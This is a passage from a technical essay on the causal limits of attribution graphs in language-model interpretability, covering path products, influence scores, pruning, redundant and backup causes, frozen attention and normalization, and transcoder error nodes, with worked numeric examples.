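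If those neurons were nodes in a graph, about a twentieth of the weight of each outgoing edge would reflect what distinguishes one capital question from another. Similarly, if a transcoder feature responds to any question about sport, its edge would include support for "basketball" that the feature also gives when the athlete plays tennis.

### Multiplying along a path

Suppose feature A has an activation of 1. Feature B receives 0.6 from A and 0.1 from a token, so its preactivation is 0.7. Like the features in Ameisen and colleagues' work, B uses the JumpReLU activation function, which outputs zero below a threshold and the preactivation above it. B's threshold is 0.5, so its activation is 0.7. Feature C receives 0.5 directly from A and 0.7 from B through a weight of 1.0, so its preactivation is 1.2.

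A's contribution to C through B is A's edge into B multiplied by the weight from B to C, which is 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.6. Multiplying the two displayed edges, 0.6 and 0.7, would give 0.42, which has no causal meaning because the second edge already includes B's activation. Dividing a displayed edge by the activation of the feature it starts from gives the weight.

The product predicts an indirect loss of 0.6 when we remove A. Adding the direct edge of 0.5 gives a predicted total of 1.1. But without A, B receives only the token's 0.1, which is below the threshold, so B switches off and C loses all of the 0.7 it received from B.

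| | A | B's activation | C's preactivation | Loss in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 1 | 0.7 | 1.2 | |
| Remove A, hold B | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 (natural direct effect) |
| Keep A, set B to its value without A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 (natural indirect effect) |
| Remove A, let B respond | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 (total effect) |

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total because the outcome is a sum. The error comes from the product, which treats B's response to A as proportional. The missing 0.1 is the token's contribution, which reaches C only if A keeps B above its threshold. An edge from the token to B shows how much the token adds, but not that this addition depends on A.

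The product is exact for small changes. If we lower A from 1 to 0.8, B falls to 0.58 and C loses 0.22, which matches the prediction from the path. The prediction holds until A has lost a third of its activation, when B reaches its threshold. Large changes can produce the opposite error. Ameisen and colleagues often set features to the negative of their original value. If we set A to −1, the predicted loss in C from the paths is twice 1.1, or 2.2. The actual loss is 1.7, because B cannot fall below zero.

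An ordinary ReLU has no jump, but it also cannot output less than zero. If B received 0.6 from A and −0.2 from the token, its activation would be 0.4. Removing A would lower B to 0, not −0.2, so C would lose only 0.4 through B, while the path would predict a loss of 0.6.

Papers use "linear" for two slightly different models, which can hide this problem. Ameisen and colleagues keep the thresholds in the local replacement model, so a change can switch features off. *DifFRACT* calls the model linear only when the set of active features is held fixed. Under that condition, B would stay on with an activation of 0.1, and the product of 0.6 would be the correct path-specific effect. Products along paths are exact in the model with a fixed active set and approximate in the model with thresholds. Neither model allows attention to respond.

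An edge into C measures the effect on C's preactivation, which can differ from the effect on its activation if C has a threshold of its own. Suppose that threshold is 0.8. Removing A while holding B fixed lowers C's preactivation by the edge's 0.5, to 0.7. This switches C off, so its activation falls by the full 1.2. Switching off B alone also lowers C's activation by 1.2. The direct, indirect and total effects on C's activation are all 1.2, because C is active only when both A and B are. Logits have no threshold, so edges into logits don't have this problem.

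Hanna and Ameisen show how much direct and full effects can differ. On prompts where a Qwen-3 model correctly chose between "a" and "an", they set the features for the coming noun, such as "accountant", to zero. On prompts where it chose wrongly, they multiplied those features by five. Zeroing the features hurt the model's performance on "an", and amplifying them greatly improved it. When they repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, the effects were much weaker, and amplification hurt performance as often as it helped. Most of the effect therefore passes through later features, so a reader who looked only at the direct edges from the noun features to the article would underestimate it.

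### The influence score

A graph with thousands of nodes has far too many paths to follow one by one. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes with an influence score that covers every path at once. They replace each edge by its absolute value (or, as an alternative, set negative edges to zero) and divide the edges into each node by their sum, so that each node's inputs add up to one. With these shares arranged in a matrix N, the total over paths of every length is

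N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

I is the identity matrix. The entries of N² cover paths of two steps, those of N³ paths of three steps, and so on. *SCAN* (2026), a method for editing a model's knowledge, also adds up attributions over paths of every length, and gives a closed form for the sum when the matrix has a norm below one. An attribution graph doesn't need that condition because it has no loops, so no path is longer than the number of nodes and the series is finite.

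In the original example, A supplies 0.5/1.2 of C's input directly. B supplies 0.7/1.2, and A supplies 0.6/0.7 of B's. A's influence on C is

0.5/1.2 + (0.7/1.2) × (0.6/0.7) = 0.417 + 0.5 = 0.917

A's influence score on C equals the loss predicted by the paths, 1.1, divided by C's preactivation of 1.2. In general, if all edges are positive, there are no bias terms and every active feature's activation equals its preactivation, the influence score is the fraction of the target's preactivation that the products along the paths attribute to the source. The score therefore has the same error as those products, since removing A actually reduces C's activation to zero.

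Once edges have mixed signs, the score no longer measures any kind of effect, because it uses absolute values and so counts opposing routes as if they reinforced each other. If B inhibits C with a weight of −1.0 and another feature, D, contributes 1.0, C's preactivation is now 0.5 − 0.7 + 1.0 = 0.8, and A's influence is 0.5. Removing A takes away its direct 0.5 but also switches off B, which was suppressing C by 0.7, so C's preactivation rises by 0.2. If A's direct edge were 0.7 instead of 0.5, A's influence would be 0.54, but removing A would not change C's preactivation.

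Influence is still useful for deciding which features to examine, and Ameisen and colleagues found that it correlates with the measured effects of removing features. But a correlation across many features doesn't give the direction of any one feature's effect. To find the total effect in the local replacement model, we can keep the signs and check for crossed thresholds, or run that model again without the feature.

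The scores also overlap. In the original example, A has a score of 0.917, B has 0.583 and the token has 0.083. These add up to 1.583 because the influence A sends through B counts for both. So if some features carry 30% of the influence, the others can still carry more than 70%.

The logits at the end of the graph determine which outcome the score refers to. Ameisen and colleagues weight each candidate token by its probability, so a feature can score highly by supporting "basketball" and "football" equally, without affecting the choice between them. Hanna and Ameisen describe a similar case. They measured how much of the flow from the prompt to the logits passed through features for the planned noun. The share was larger when the model correctly chose "an" than when it failed to, but it was never large. They suggest that much of the flow passes through features for articles in general, which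 promote both "a" and "an". *Circuit-Diff* (2026), which compares graphs before and after an edit to a model's factual knowledge, starts from a single logit, so its score is a share of the attribution for that token alone. Comparing two answers still requires the signed difference between the edges to their logits.

### What pruning removes

Pruning uses the same score. Ameisen and colleagues sort the nodes by influence and keep those at the top of the list that account for about 80% of the total. They then recompute the influence in the smaller graph and score each edge by its share of the target's input times the target's own influence, keeping the edges that make up 98%. The number of edges typically falls by a factor of about 500. (Anyone who reimplements this should know that the published pseudocode multiplies the influence matrix by the logit weights without transposing it first, which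 contradicts the description in the text.)

They describe the thresholds as arbitrary, chosen by hand to keep important paths while making graphs readable. The choice makes a considerable difference, as the table shows for one acronym prompt at four node thresholds. Completeness measures how much of the important nodes' input the remaining graph accounts for.

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
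|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

A missing edge in a pruned graph is therefore weak evidence that one feature does not affect another. In the original example, suppose we rank features and inputs together, as *DifFRACT* does, and keep the fewest nodes that reach 80%. We would keep A and B and drop the token, so the pruned graph would lack the 0.1 that made the actual loss larger than predicted.

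*CIRCUS* (2026) addresses the arbitrariness by pruning the same graph under many settings and recording how often each edge survives. An edge that survives under every setting tried is a better candidate for a published diagram, because its inclusion doesn't depend on which of those settings was chosen. But its survival is not further evidence about the underlying model, because every pruned version comes from the same full graph.

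An edge between two supernodes sums the edges from all the source features and takes a weighted average over the target features, so it does not measure the effect on any single preactivation. *DifFRACT* merges the copies of a feature at different positions by adding their edges. This preserves the total but can hide cancellation, for example when a feature excites the target from one part of an image and inhibits it from another.

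### Why a chain of causes can fail

Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that strong edges from A to B and from B to C do not imply that C depends on A, because counterfactual dependence is not transitive. Mueller uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking. But the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder, so survival does not depend on the boulder.

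The boulder example has the same structure as the one in which A's two routes to C cancelled. The boulder threatens the hiker directly, but it also protects the hiker by making them duck. A graph of the incident would show a positive path from boulder to ducking to survival, which would be correct as a path-specific effect. But it would be wrong to conclude that the hiker needed the boulder to survive.

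Mueller reports two conditions, due to Halpern, that together guarantee transitivity. The first is that for each possible value of B, some value of A produces it. The second is that B lies on every causal path from A to C. Mueller expects the first to fail in most neural networks because many other units influence B, and the second because the number of parallel paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. The entire residual stream at one layer would satisfy the second condition, but it is too coarse to be interpretable. The basketball features in the Michael Jordan graph don't satisfy the second condition, since the Michael Jordan features also have direct edges to the logit.

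These puzzles concern events that either happen or don't, but Mueller argues that a similar problem arises with the continuous quantities in a neural network, where A can strongly affect B and B can strongly affect the output while A has very little effect on the output. Researchers also turn continuous effects into yes-or-no causes whenever they keep only those above a threshold, as they do when pruning attribution graphs.

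Mueller advises treating each edge as purely local by default and staying agnostic about whether one node affects another when no edge joins them, unless the node between them is a bottleneck. We can be somewhat more precise about an attribution graph because its edges have signs and sizes. A chain of positive edges from A to C supports the claim that A raises C along that route in the local replacement model, provided the features between them stay active. To say what happens to C when A is removed, we also have to account for every other route from A to C.

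Nodes that have no effect on the final answer can also be worth keeping. Mueller examined an existing circuit for how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues a numbered list. It included a feature for succession, the step from one number to the next, but this feature had no inputs, because the method had kept only components that changed the output. Mueller rebuilt the circuit with the succession feature's activation as the outcome. The new circuit ran from features for single numbers, through features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. Anyone tracing where a feature comes from should likewise make it the target of the graph, as *DifFRACT* does, because pruning by influence on the logits might remove the nodes that explain the feature.

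### Redundant causes

Mueller's other argument concerns effects with more than one sufficient cause. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Without one of the rocks, the bottle still breaks, so someone who tests by removing one cause at a time would conclude that neither rock mattered.

Transcoder features can produce the same pattern. Suppose features P and Q each have an activation of 1 and each contribute 1 to a target C. Each also contributes 1 to a feature E, which has a threshold of 1.5 and so is active only when both are present. E then has an activation of 2 and inhibits C with a weight of −0.5, so C's preactivation is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If we remove P, E switches off and C still receives 1 from Q. Removing only Q also leaves C at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. The signed sum over paths is 0.5 for P and 0.5 for Q.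 This is a reasonable way to divide their joint effect of 1, although removing either feature alone would not confirm it.

The graph has an advantage over single removals here. It gives each active source an edge, even if another source would have been enough, so both P and Q appear in it. If an experiment removes one of them and nothing changes, its edge may still be correct.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for such patterns among the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small as it completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They distinguished OR gates, where any one input is enough, from AND gates, where all inputs are necessary, and ADDER gates, where the inputs' contributions add up. Removing one input of an OR gate had little effect, whereas removing one input of an AND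 gate did about as much damage as removing two. The inputs to OR gates came almost exclusively from components with the same function. Several similar features with edges to the same target may therefore be redundant, which is a reason to remove them together. The ADDER gates contributed far more to the output than the other gates, which suggests that adding up contributions is often a fair approximation.

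Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous redundant causes in a large language model, and expected that several causes of one effect usually add up, so that each makes a measurable difference. Yavuz's 2026 experiments fit that expectation, although they at first seem to suggest the opposite. Yavuz used two-step questions, such as one whose answer is "Scar" and whose intermediate step is "Simba". Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the first step into the run on such a question usually changed the preferred answer to the intermediate one.

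Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. But the effects on the logits were close to additive, with a group's effect somewhat smaller than the sum of its neurons' effects. Two such subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only slightly preferred its original answer, but in only 4 of the other 13. Much of the apparent redundancy could therefore come from counting changed answers, since a small change in the logits is enough to reverse a close decision.

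Backup causes are harder to represent in a graph. In Mueller's variant of the bottle story, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives. Philosophers call this preemption, and researchers have found it in language models. In the "Mary and John" task, three attention heads in GPT-2 small copy the name "Mary" to the end of the sentence. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the logit difference between the two names by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads take over. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

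Gong and colleagues also prove that a dormant backup can have the same activation, derivative and single-removal effect in the intact model as a component that does nothing. To tell them apart, they first remove the main components and then see which others have become more important. A backup feature that was inactive in the intact run normally has no node in an attribution graph, so it can't be detected from the edges or influence scores.

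## Checking what frozen attention and normalization leave out

Attention patterns and normalization denominators affected the answer, unlike a dormant backup feature, but an attribution graph treats them as constants. Removing a feature from the underlying model can change where attention heads attend and how strongly each layer scales its input, and both changes can alter the answer.

### An attention weight multiplies what the head copies

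An attention head's contribution to a target is the attention weight times the content the head copies. A feature can change the content through the head's OV part and the weight through its QK part. The weight therefore mediates the feature's effect on the target, and because the weight multiplies the content, the two effects interact.

Suppose feature x has an activation of 1, and a head copies information from x's position to a target. The head's attention weight on that position is 0.8 with x and 0.2 without x. At an attention weight of 1, the copied content would contribute 3 to the target with x and 1 without x. We assume the other positions contribute nothing. Since x supplies 2 of the 3 units of content, its edge is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.

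| | Attention weight | Content | Target | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.8 | 3 | 2.4 | |
| Remove x, hold attention | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | −1.6 (natural direct effect) |
| Keep x, set attention to its value without x | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | −1.8 (natural indirect effect) |
| Remove x, let attention respond | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −2.2 (total effect) |

The direct and indirect effects add up to −3.4, so the interaction is +1.2. The interaction is positive because the two losses overlap. Once x's content is gone, moving attention away from x cannot remove it again.

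The edge equals the natural direct effect of removing x, with the sign flipped, but the size of the direct effect now depends on whether we start with or without x. If we start without x and add it while holding attention at 0.2, the target rises by only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The edge of 1.6 measures x's contribution at a level of attention that x helped to produce.

The edge from x can even have the wrong sign for predicting what happens when x is removed. If the target is the attention weight times the content, and removing x lowers the content from 3 to 1 but raises the weight from 0.2 to 0.8, the edge computed with the weight frozen at 0.2 is +0.4. That predicts a fall of 0.4 in the target, but the target rises from 0.6 to 0.8. An edge can also be zero when the effect is large. If removing x leaves the content at 3 but lowers the weight from 0.8 to 0.2, the edge is zero and the target falls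 by 1.8.

In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" has minimal influence on the answer in the graph, but they hypothesize that it acts mainly by changing attention patterns.

Letting attention respond and then taking a gradient doesn't solve the problem. If weight and content both change in proportion to x, the gradient at x = 1 predicts a loss of 3.4, because it adds the direct and indirect effects and ignores their interaction. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same double counting in the QK part, where the query and the key can depend on the same input. In its example, an input of 3 gives a query of 12 and a key of 15, whose product is 180. Setting the input to zero removes 180,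 but the gradient predicts a loss of 360. The paper's correction halves the gradient wherever two such factors multiply. This is exact in its example, where both factors fall to zero, but in ours it would give a loss of 1.7 instead of the correct 2.2.

Attention weights also compete, because they sum to one. Edin and colleagues give the example of a head with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions whose contents are 1, 1 and 0. Blocking attention to either of the first two positions shifts its weight to the other, so the output stays at 1. Blocking both shifts the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0. They call this attention self-repair and explain it with the gradient of the output z with respect to one attention score:

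∂z/∂a_j = s_j Σ_k s_k (g_j − g_k)

Here a_j is the score for position j before the head turns scores into weights, s_j is the resulting weight, and g_j is the effect of that weight on the output. If every position with a substantial weight has the same g, the gradient is close to zero, even if the output depends heavily on those positions together. As with the redundant features P and Q, an attribution graph would give each of the first two positions an edge of 0.5, although the head could produce its output with only one of them.

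### What the graphs missed in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which attention was not central to the computation. They also found many prompts for which frozen attention made their graphs "essentially useless", and published two examples.

The first prompt is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from features for "Sally" to the "Sally" logit and to features that promote saying "Sally". These edges show that the model copied the name from earlier in the text, but not why it attended to that word. It did so because the QK part of attention matched the second "Aunt" to the first. Researchers had already explained this mechanism, called induction, in two-layer attention-only models, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that the case might count as a regression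 from earlier work.

The other prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature active on the tokens after "(b)", and to the letter itself. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues then found three features that are active on the correct option, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role. They therefore proposed that attention heads attend to the option marked as correct and copy its letter. They describe much of this as conjecture. The model might instead tag "B" and "1945" as belonging together and use the tag to attend directly to the letter.

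Both graphs may still support conclusions about the copied content. For example, suppressing the "Sally" features will probably lower the "Sally" logit. But the first "Aunt" is also relevant, despite the missing edges.

The same gap could affect the Michael Jordan graph. The words "plays the sport of" might direct attention to the athlete's name as well as supporting sports in general. If so, they would help select "basketball" through a route that has no edges in the graph.

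### Tracing attention scores to pairs of features

Anthropic's researchers had already tried several ways to include attention. *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues) reports preliminary experiments with an imitation attention layer made of many simple heads. Some of these heads were interpretable, but unresolved training problems made the results messy. Sparse autoencoders trained on attention outputs made graphs somewhat clearer. They showed at which layer and position attention had acted, but not why a head attended there.

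Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a method in July 2025 that does address this question. They start from the attention score, the number that a head computes for each pair of positions before turning the scores into weights:

score = r_qᵀ W_QK r_k

The vector r_q is the residual stream at the position that receives information (the query side), and r_k is the residual stream at the position the head might attend to (the key side). The matrix W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. The attention score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each vector when the other is fixed.

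Kamath and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer. This lets them write each stream as a sum of feature vectors f, scaled by their activations a, plus a bias and a reconstruction error. Multiplying out the two sums gives

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j (f_iᵀ W_QK f_j) + terms with a bias or an error

where i runs over the features on the query side and j over those on the key side. Each term, called a QK attribution, measures how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. The terms add up to the score exactly, so a researcher can sort them by size and read off the most important pairs. If the model normalizes the stream first, the method treats that step as linear, so the denominators remain frozen.

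To make use of these scores, a researcher also has to know which heads carry an edge. The number of chains of heads behind an ordinary edge grows exponentially with the number of layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by drawing edges only between features in adjacent layers, so the signal passes through at most one head. For a source s and a target t at positions p_s and p_t, the part of the edge that attention carries is

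Σ_h a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) × attention_h(p_s, p_t)

The vectors v_s and v_t belong to the two features, O_h V_h is the OV part of head h, and the last factor is its attention weight. Each term is a head loading, the share of the edge carried by one head. A reader can find the heads with the largest loadings on an edge and list the feature pairs that contribute to those heads' attention scores.

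This method makes the MLP steps nonlinear again. The new nodes are autoencoder features on either side of an MLP, so edges through the MLP depend on the prompt, which transcoders were designed to prevent. Kamath and colleagues warn that the attributions may be uninterpretable or highly local to one prompt. They had tried two other designs, but these accumulated so much reconstruction error across layers that error nodes dominated the graphs.

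QK attributions also explain attention scores rather than attention weights, which depend on the scores at every position. With two positions, a score of 2 gives a weight of 0.88 if the other score is 0, but only 0.5 if the other score is also 2. Explaining why a head attended to one word may therefore require explaining why its score for another word was low. Kamath and colleagues have the attributions for all positions but still search for important inhibitory effects by hand.

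A large term in an attention score may not matter at all, because adding the same amount to every position's score leaves the attention weights unchanged. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) therefore ranks model components by how much their contributions vary across positions. Its method, UNPACK, traces credit backwards through queries, keys and values without any intervention. On the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 small, UNPACK recovered all three connections between groups of heads that earlier interventions had established, including whether each ran through a query, a key or a value.

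*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) separates an attention head's default behaviour from its response to the current text by splitting each query and key into an average part and a specific part. This gives four contributions to the attention score. The one that combines the average part of the query with the specific part of the key shows what the head tends to attend to regardless of the current word.

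### Testing the explanations of attention

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues found that the heads copying "Sally" combine two heuristics, attending to any name and attending to names of aunts and uncles. A different group of heads had already marked "Sally" as following "Aunt". This second group's attention scores came mainly from "first name" features on the query side paired with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side.

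To test this, they chose heads with high loadings and changed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only where those heads' QK parts read them. The copied content stayed the same, so the experiment isolated the effect through attention, as the −1.8 in the table above does. When they removed the features, Haiku stopped copying "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

Getting this result required intervening on roughly 3–10% of all heads. The suspected reason is that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer starts to. Freezing the attention patterns of the other heads cut the number needed for the same effect by more than half. Freezing can therefore make a small group of heads look more decisive than it is when the model runs freely.

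The method also filled in other graphs from the original work:

- Haiku correctly completes a French sentence asking for the opposite of "petit" (small) with "grand" (large). The original graph had edges from "small" to "large" features but did not show what caused the reversal. Kamath and colleagues found that a limited group of heads carried these edges. Suppressing the "opposite" features on the query side made Haiku predict synonyms of "petit", such as "faible".
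- In the multiple-choice question, the heads had a general tendency to attend to correct answers, which became stronger when the context called for a choice. Kamath and colleagues supported this account by weakening the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to option A or C. They could not trace how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.
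- Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow, and "No" if the question says red. In both cases, important edges came from similar features on "banana", but different heads carried them. One group attends to "banana" when the stated colour fits, and the other when it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

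The banana example shows most clearly why the missing information matters. The features on "banana" led to different answers depending on which attention heads carried their signal, so the features alone could not explain the difference.

These experiments are good evidence that the chosen feature pairs affect attention, and that this affects the answer, on a few prompts in one model. They do not show that the pairs are a complete explanation. When the name is "Aunt Mary Sue", at least two kinds of feature pair contribute independently to the same score, and Kamath and colleagues call even this description "a dramatic oversimplification".

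Other researchers have reached similar explanations without sparse autoencoders. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds query and key features without training any auxiliary model. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) divides each head's weights into query, key, value and output components. For a head that suppresses names in the "Mary and John" task, it finds that the attention from "to" to "Mary" comes mainly from query components for prepositions and verbs and a key component for names. An ablation confirmed that these components shift the attention pattern, but many other components remain poorly understood.

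### Making attention sparser or replacing it

Head loadings are less useful if dozens of heads carry every edge. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of heads per edge by changing the model itself. They add an on–off gate to every connection between two positions and train the model to close as many gates as possible while keeping its prediction error near the original level. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections and OLMo-7B kept 0.44%. Prediction loss rose only slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 for OLMo-7B.

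On a letter-sequence copying task, 9 heads accounted for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. Draye and colleagues then trained cross-layer transcoders for both versions of GPT-2 and compared ten pruned attribution graphs. Accounting for 90% of an average edge took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model. Computing these contributions took minutes per graph instead of hours.

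One graph was for the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is". In the sparse model, five heads carried 80% of the influence from the "large" features to the "small" logit, while the same share took more than 40 heads in the original model. With so few heads, Draye and colleagues could trace what had shaped the heads' queries and keys. Features for "opposite" and "large" drove the keys, and features for bracketed tokens mainly drove the queries.

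Sparse training makes graphs easier to read, but it also changes the model they describe. The five heads explain the retrained GPT-2, and the original may distribute the same computation differently or use another mechanism. A developer who deploys the sparse version can use the graph directly, while the result is only a hypothesis about the original until someone tests it there.

OpenMOSS, a research team at Fudan University, extends the replacement model and leaves the original model unchanged. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced Lorsa, an imitation attention layer made of many small units, only a few of which are active at once. Each unit copies information along a single direction, and groups of units share one QK part. Performance dropped when the researchers gave the QK parts fewer dimensions than the original heads had,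 so they kept the original size. This is consistent with the "Aunt Mary Sue" example, in which one score depended on several independent matches.

In February 2026, OpenMOSS combined Lorsa with transcoders to form what it calls Complete Replacement Models, according to the release notes for its software package, *Llamascopium*. That April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that anyone could make such graphs for the model Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. Attention units appear as triangular nodes. Selecting one displays the features, and pairs of features, that contributed most to its attention, as Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* explains.

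But Lorsa is an approximation, so this explanation applies to the original attention heads only if the new units respond to changes the way those heads do. Frozen attention is still used. *DifFRACT*, published in June 2026, calls explaining the attention pattern "a separate, harder problem" and leaves it to future work.

### Normalization as a shared mediator

Normalization divides by the size of the whole residual stream, so removing a feature rescales everything else at the same position. The denominator is therefore a mediator between each feature and almost every later component.

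Suppose x contributes a vector of length 3 to the stream and everything else contributes a perpendicular vector of length 4, so the whole stream has length 5. If normalization divides by this length and a target gives both directions weight 1, its preactivation is (3 + 4)/5 = 1.4, and x's edge accounts for 3/5 = 0.6. Without x, the stream has length 4 and the preactivation is 4/4 = 1. Removing x therefore lowers the preactivation by 0.4, not 0.6, because the contribution from the rest of the stream rises from 0.8 to 1. The preactivation of a target that gives weight only to the other direction would rise by 0.2, even though x has no edge to it.

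If x partly cancels the rest of the residual stream, removing x can increase the stream's norm, so normalization scales down what remains. Freezing the normalization denominator can therefore make an effect look too large or too small.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this error at GPT-2 small's final normalization step. For every attention head, they compared its direct effect on the correct token's logit with an estimate that kept the denominator fixed. Across 1,000 text sequences, the average error was 49% of the average effect. When they retrained the model to work without normalization, the error was exactly zero, which confirms that the frozen denominator had caused it.

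The 49% figure doesn't transfer directly to an attribution graph, because Baroni and colleagues measured whole attention heads rather than features and looked at the logit of a single token. Rescaling the final stream changes all the logits together, so the error may be smaller for the difference between two answers' logits. But it may be larger for an edge between distant features, because the edge passes through frozen denominators, and each step in a path adds more.

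Baroni and colleagues found that removing normalization did not significantly improve attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate intervention effects quickly. Other nonlinearities must therefore cause much of that method's error, and unfreezing the normalization denominators alone would not make an attribution graph's predictions exact.

Experiments that delete part of a model's activity confirm that the error from freezing denominators can go in either direction. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) removed a few unusually large values from the inputs to certain attention layers and tested two models on four tasks. After the deletion, the smaller model's average score was 4.49% when the denominators could respond and 15.23% when they were frozen at the deletion sites. In the larger model, freezing them lowered the score from 28.91% to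 22.27%.

When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in their local replacement model and in the underlying model, the directions of the resulting effects agreed better than their sizes, and the discrepancies grew over successive layers. They suspect that the replacement model's frozen normalization denominators distort effect sizes, but they did not test this separately. They also froze attention patterns in both models, so even perfect agreement would not have been evidence about effects that pass through attention.

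Some components may work mainly by changing the normalization denominator. In many models the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer, and Ameisen and colleagues cite a conjecture that this growth helps clear out old information. A layer can weaken an old signal by writing a much larger new one, without subtracting anything. A graph with frozen denominators would show the new signal but no inhibitory edge for the weakening of the old one.

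Researchers can also freeze the normalization denominators in the underlying model to see whether normalization is responsible for a finding. Gong and colleagues did this to check their method for detecting backup heads. Freezing the denominators raised the method's score from 0.941 to 0.983, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of backup heads from the others, so rescaling had not created the signal.

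### Signs that a graph has this problem

A few features of a graph or its prompt suggest that attention does work which the edges don't show:

- The answer already appears in the prompt, and the strongest edges run from that word straight to the same word in the output.
- The task requires choosing among options, matching a name to an earlier mention, or checking whether two things agree.
- Changing a word in the prompt changes the answer, but the word has little influence in the graph.
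- Two prompts with different answers have nearly the same source features, as in the banana example.

Errors from frozen normalization show up differently from errors from frozen attention. An intervention may change the expected features in the expected direction but by the wrong amount, or it may change many apparently unrelated features at the same position.

We can check a particular claim by making the same intervention in the underlying model three times, first with everything free to respond, then with the attention patterns frozen at their original values, and finally with the normalization denominators frozen too. For feature x in the table, where normalization plays no part, the change would be −2.2 with attention free and −1.6 with it frozen. The edge leaves out the difference of −0.6. If attention and normalization both respond, the split of the omitted effect between them depends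 on which we freeze first, because they can interact.

This test must include the features that might direct attention. Suppressing only the "Sally" features, for example, could give similar results in all three runs without testing the role of "Aunt". If the result of the last run differs from the local replacement model's prediction for the same change, attention and normalization cannot explain the difference, which probably comes from the transcoder.

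## Checking what the transcoder omits or changes

An intervention on the underlying model can have different effects from those the graph predicts, even if we freeze attention patterns and normalization denominators in both. The transcoder may have missed part of an MLP layer's output, and that part may respond to the change. A feature that was off, and therefore has no node, may switch on. The transcoder may also reproduce the layers' outputs through steps that the model doesn't take.

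### Error nodes as unmeasured mediators

An error node holds the transcoder's reconstruction error at one layer:

error(x) = MLP(x) − transcoder(x)

Here x is the layer's input on the original prompt. Both terms depend on x, so changing an earlier feature usually changes the error too. The graph can't show this because it holds the error constant.

Suppose feature F has an activation of 1 and contributes 0.6 to feature G, and an error node contributes another 0.2 to G. Feature H receives 0.8 from G and 0.4 from the same error node. We assume thresholds don't affect G or H. Suppose also that the error, which is the part of the MLP output that the transcoder missed, depends entirely on F, so it disappears when we remove F.

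| | Local replacement model | Underlying model |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in G without F | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Fall in H without F | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Fall in H without F, with G held fixed | 0 | 0.4 |

The graph has no edge from F to H, but F has a direct effect of 0.4 on H in the underlying model. The graph also understates the effect through G, because F raises G partly through the missing component. The error is an unmeasured mediator that also influences a measured one, like the disturbed sleep in the drug example, so the graph is wrong about both the direct effect and the effect through G.

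To check whether this matters for a particular claim, we can remove the source feature in the underlying model, with attention patterns and denominators frozen, and compute the reconstruction errors again. The input to a target t that the graph leaves out is

Σ_ℓ e_t · (J_ℓ Δerror_ℓ)

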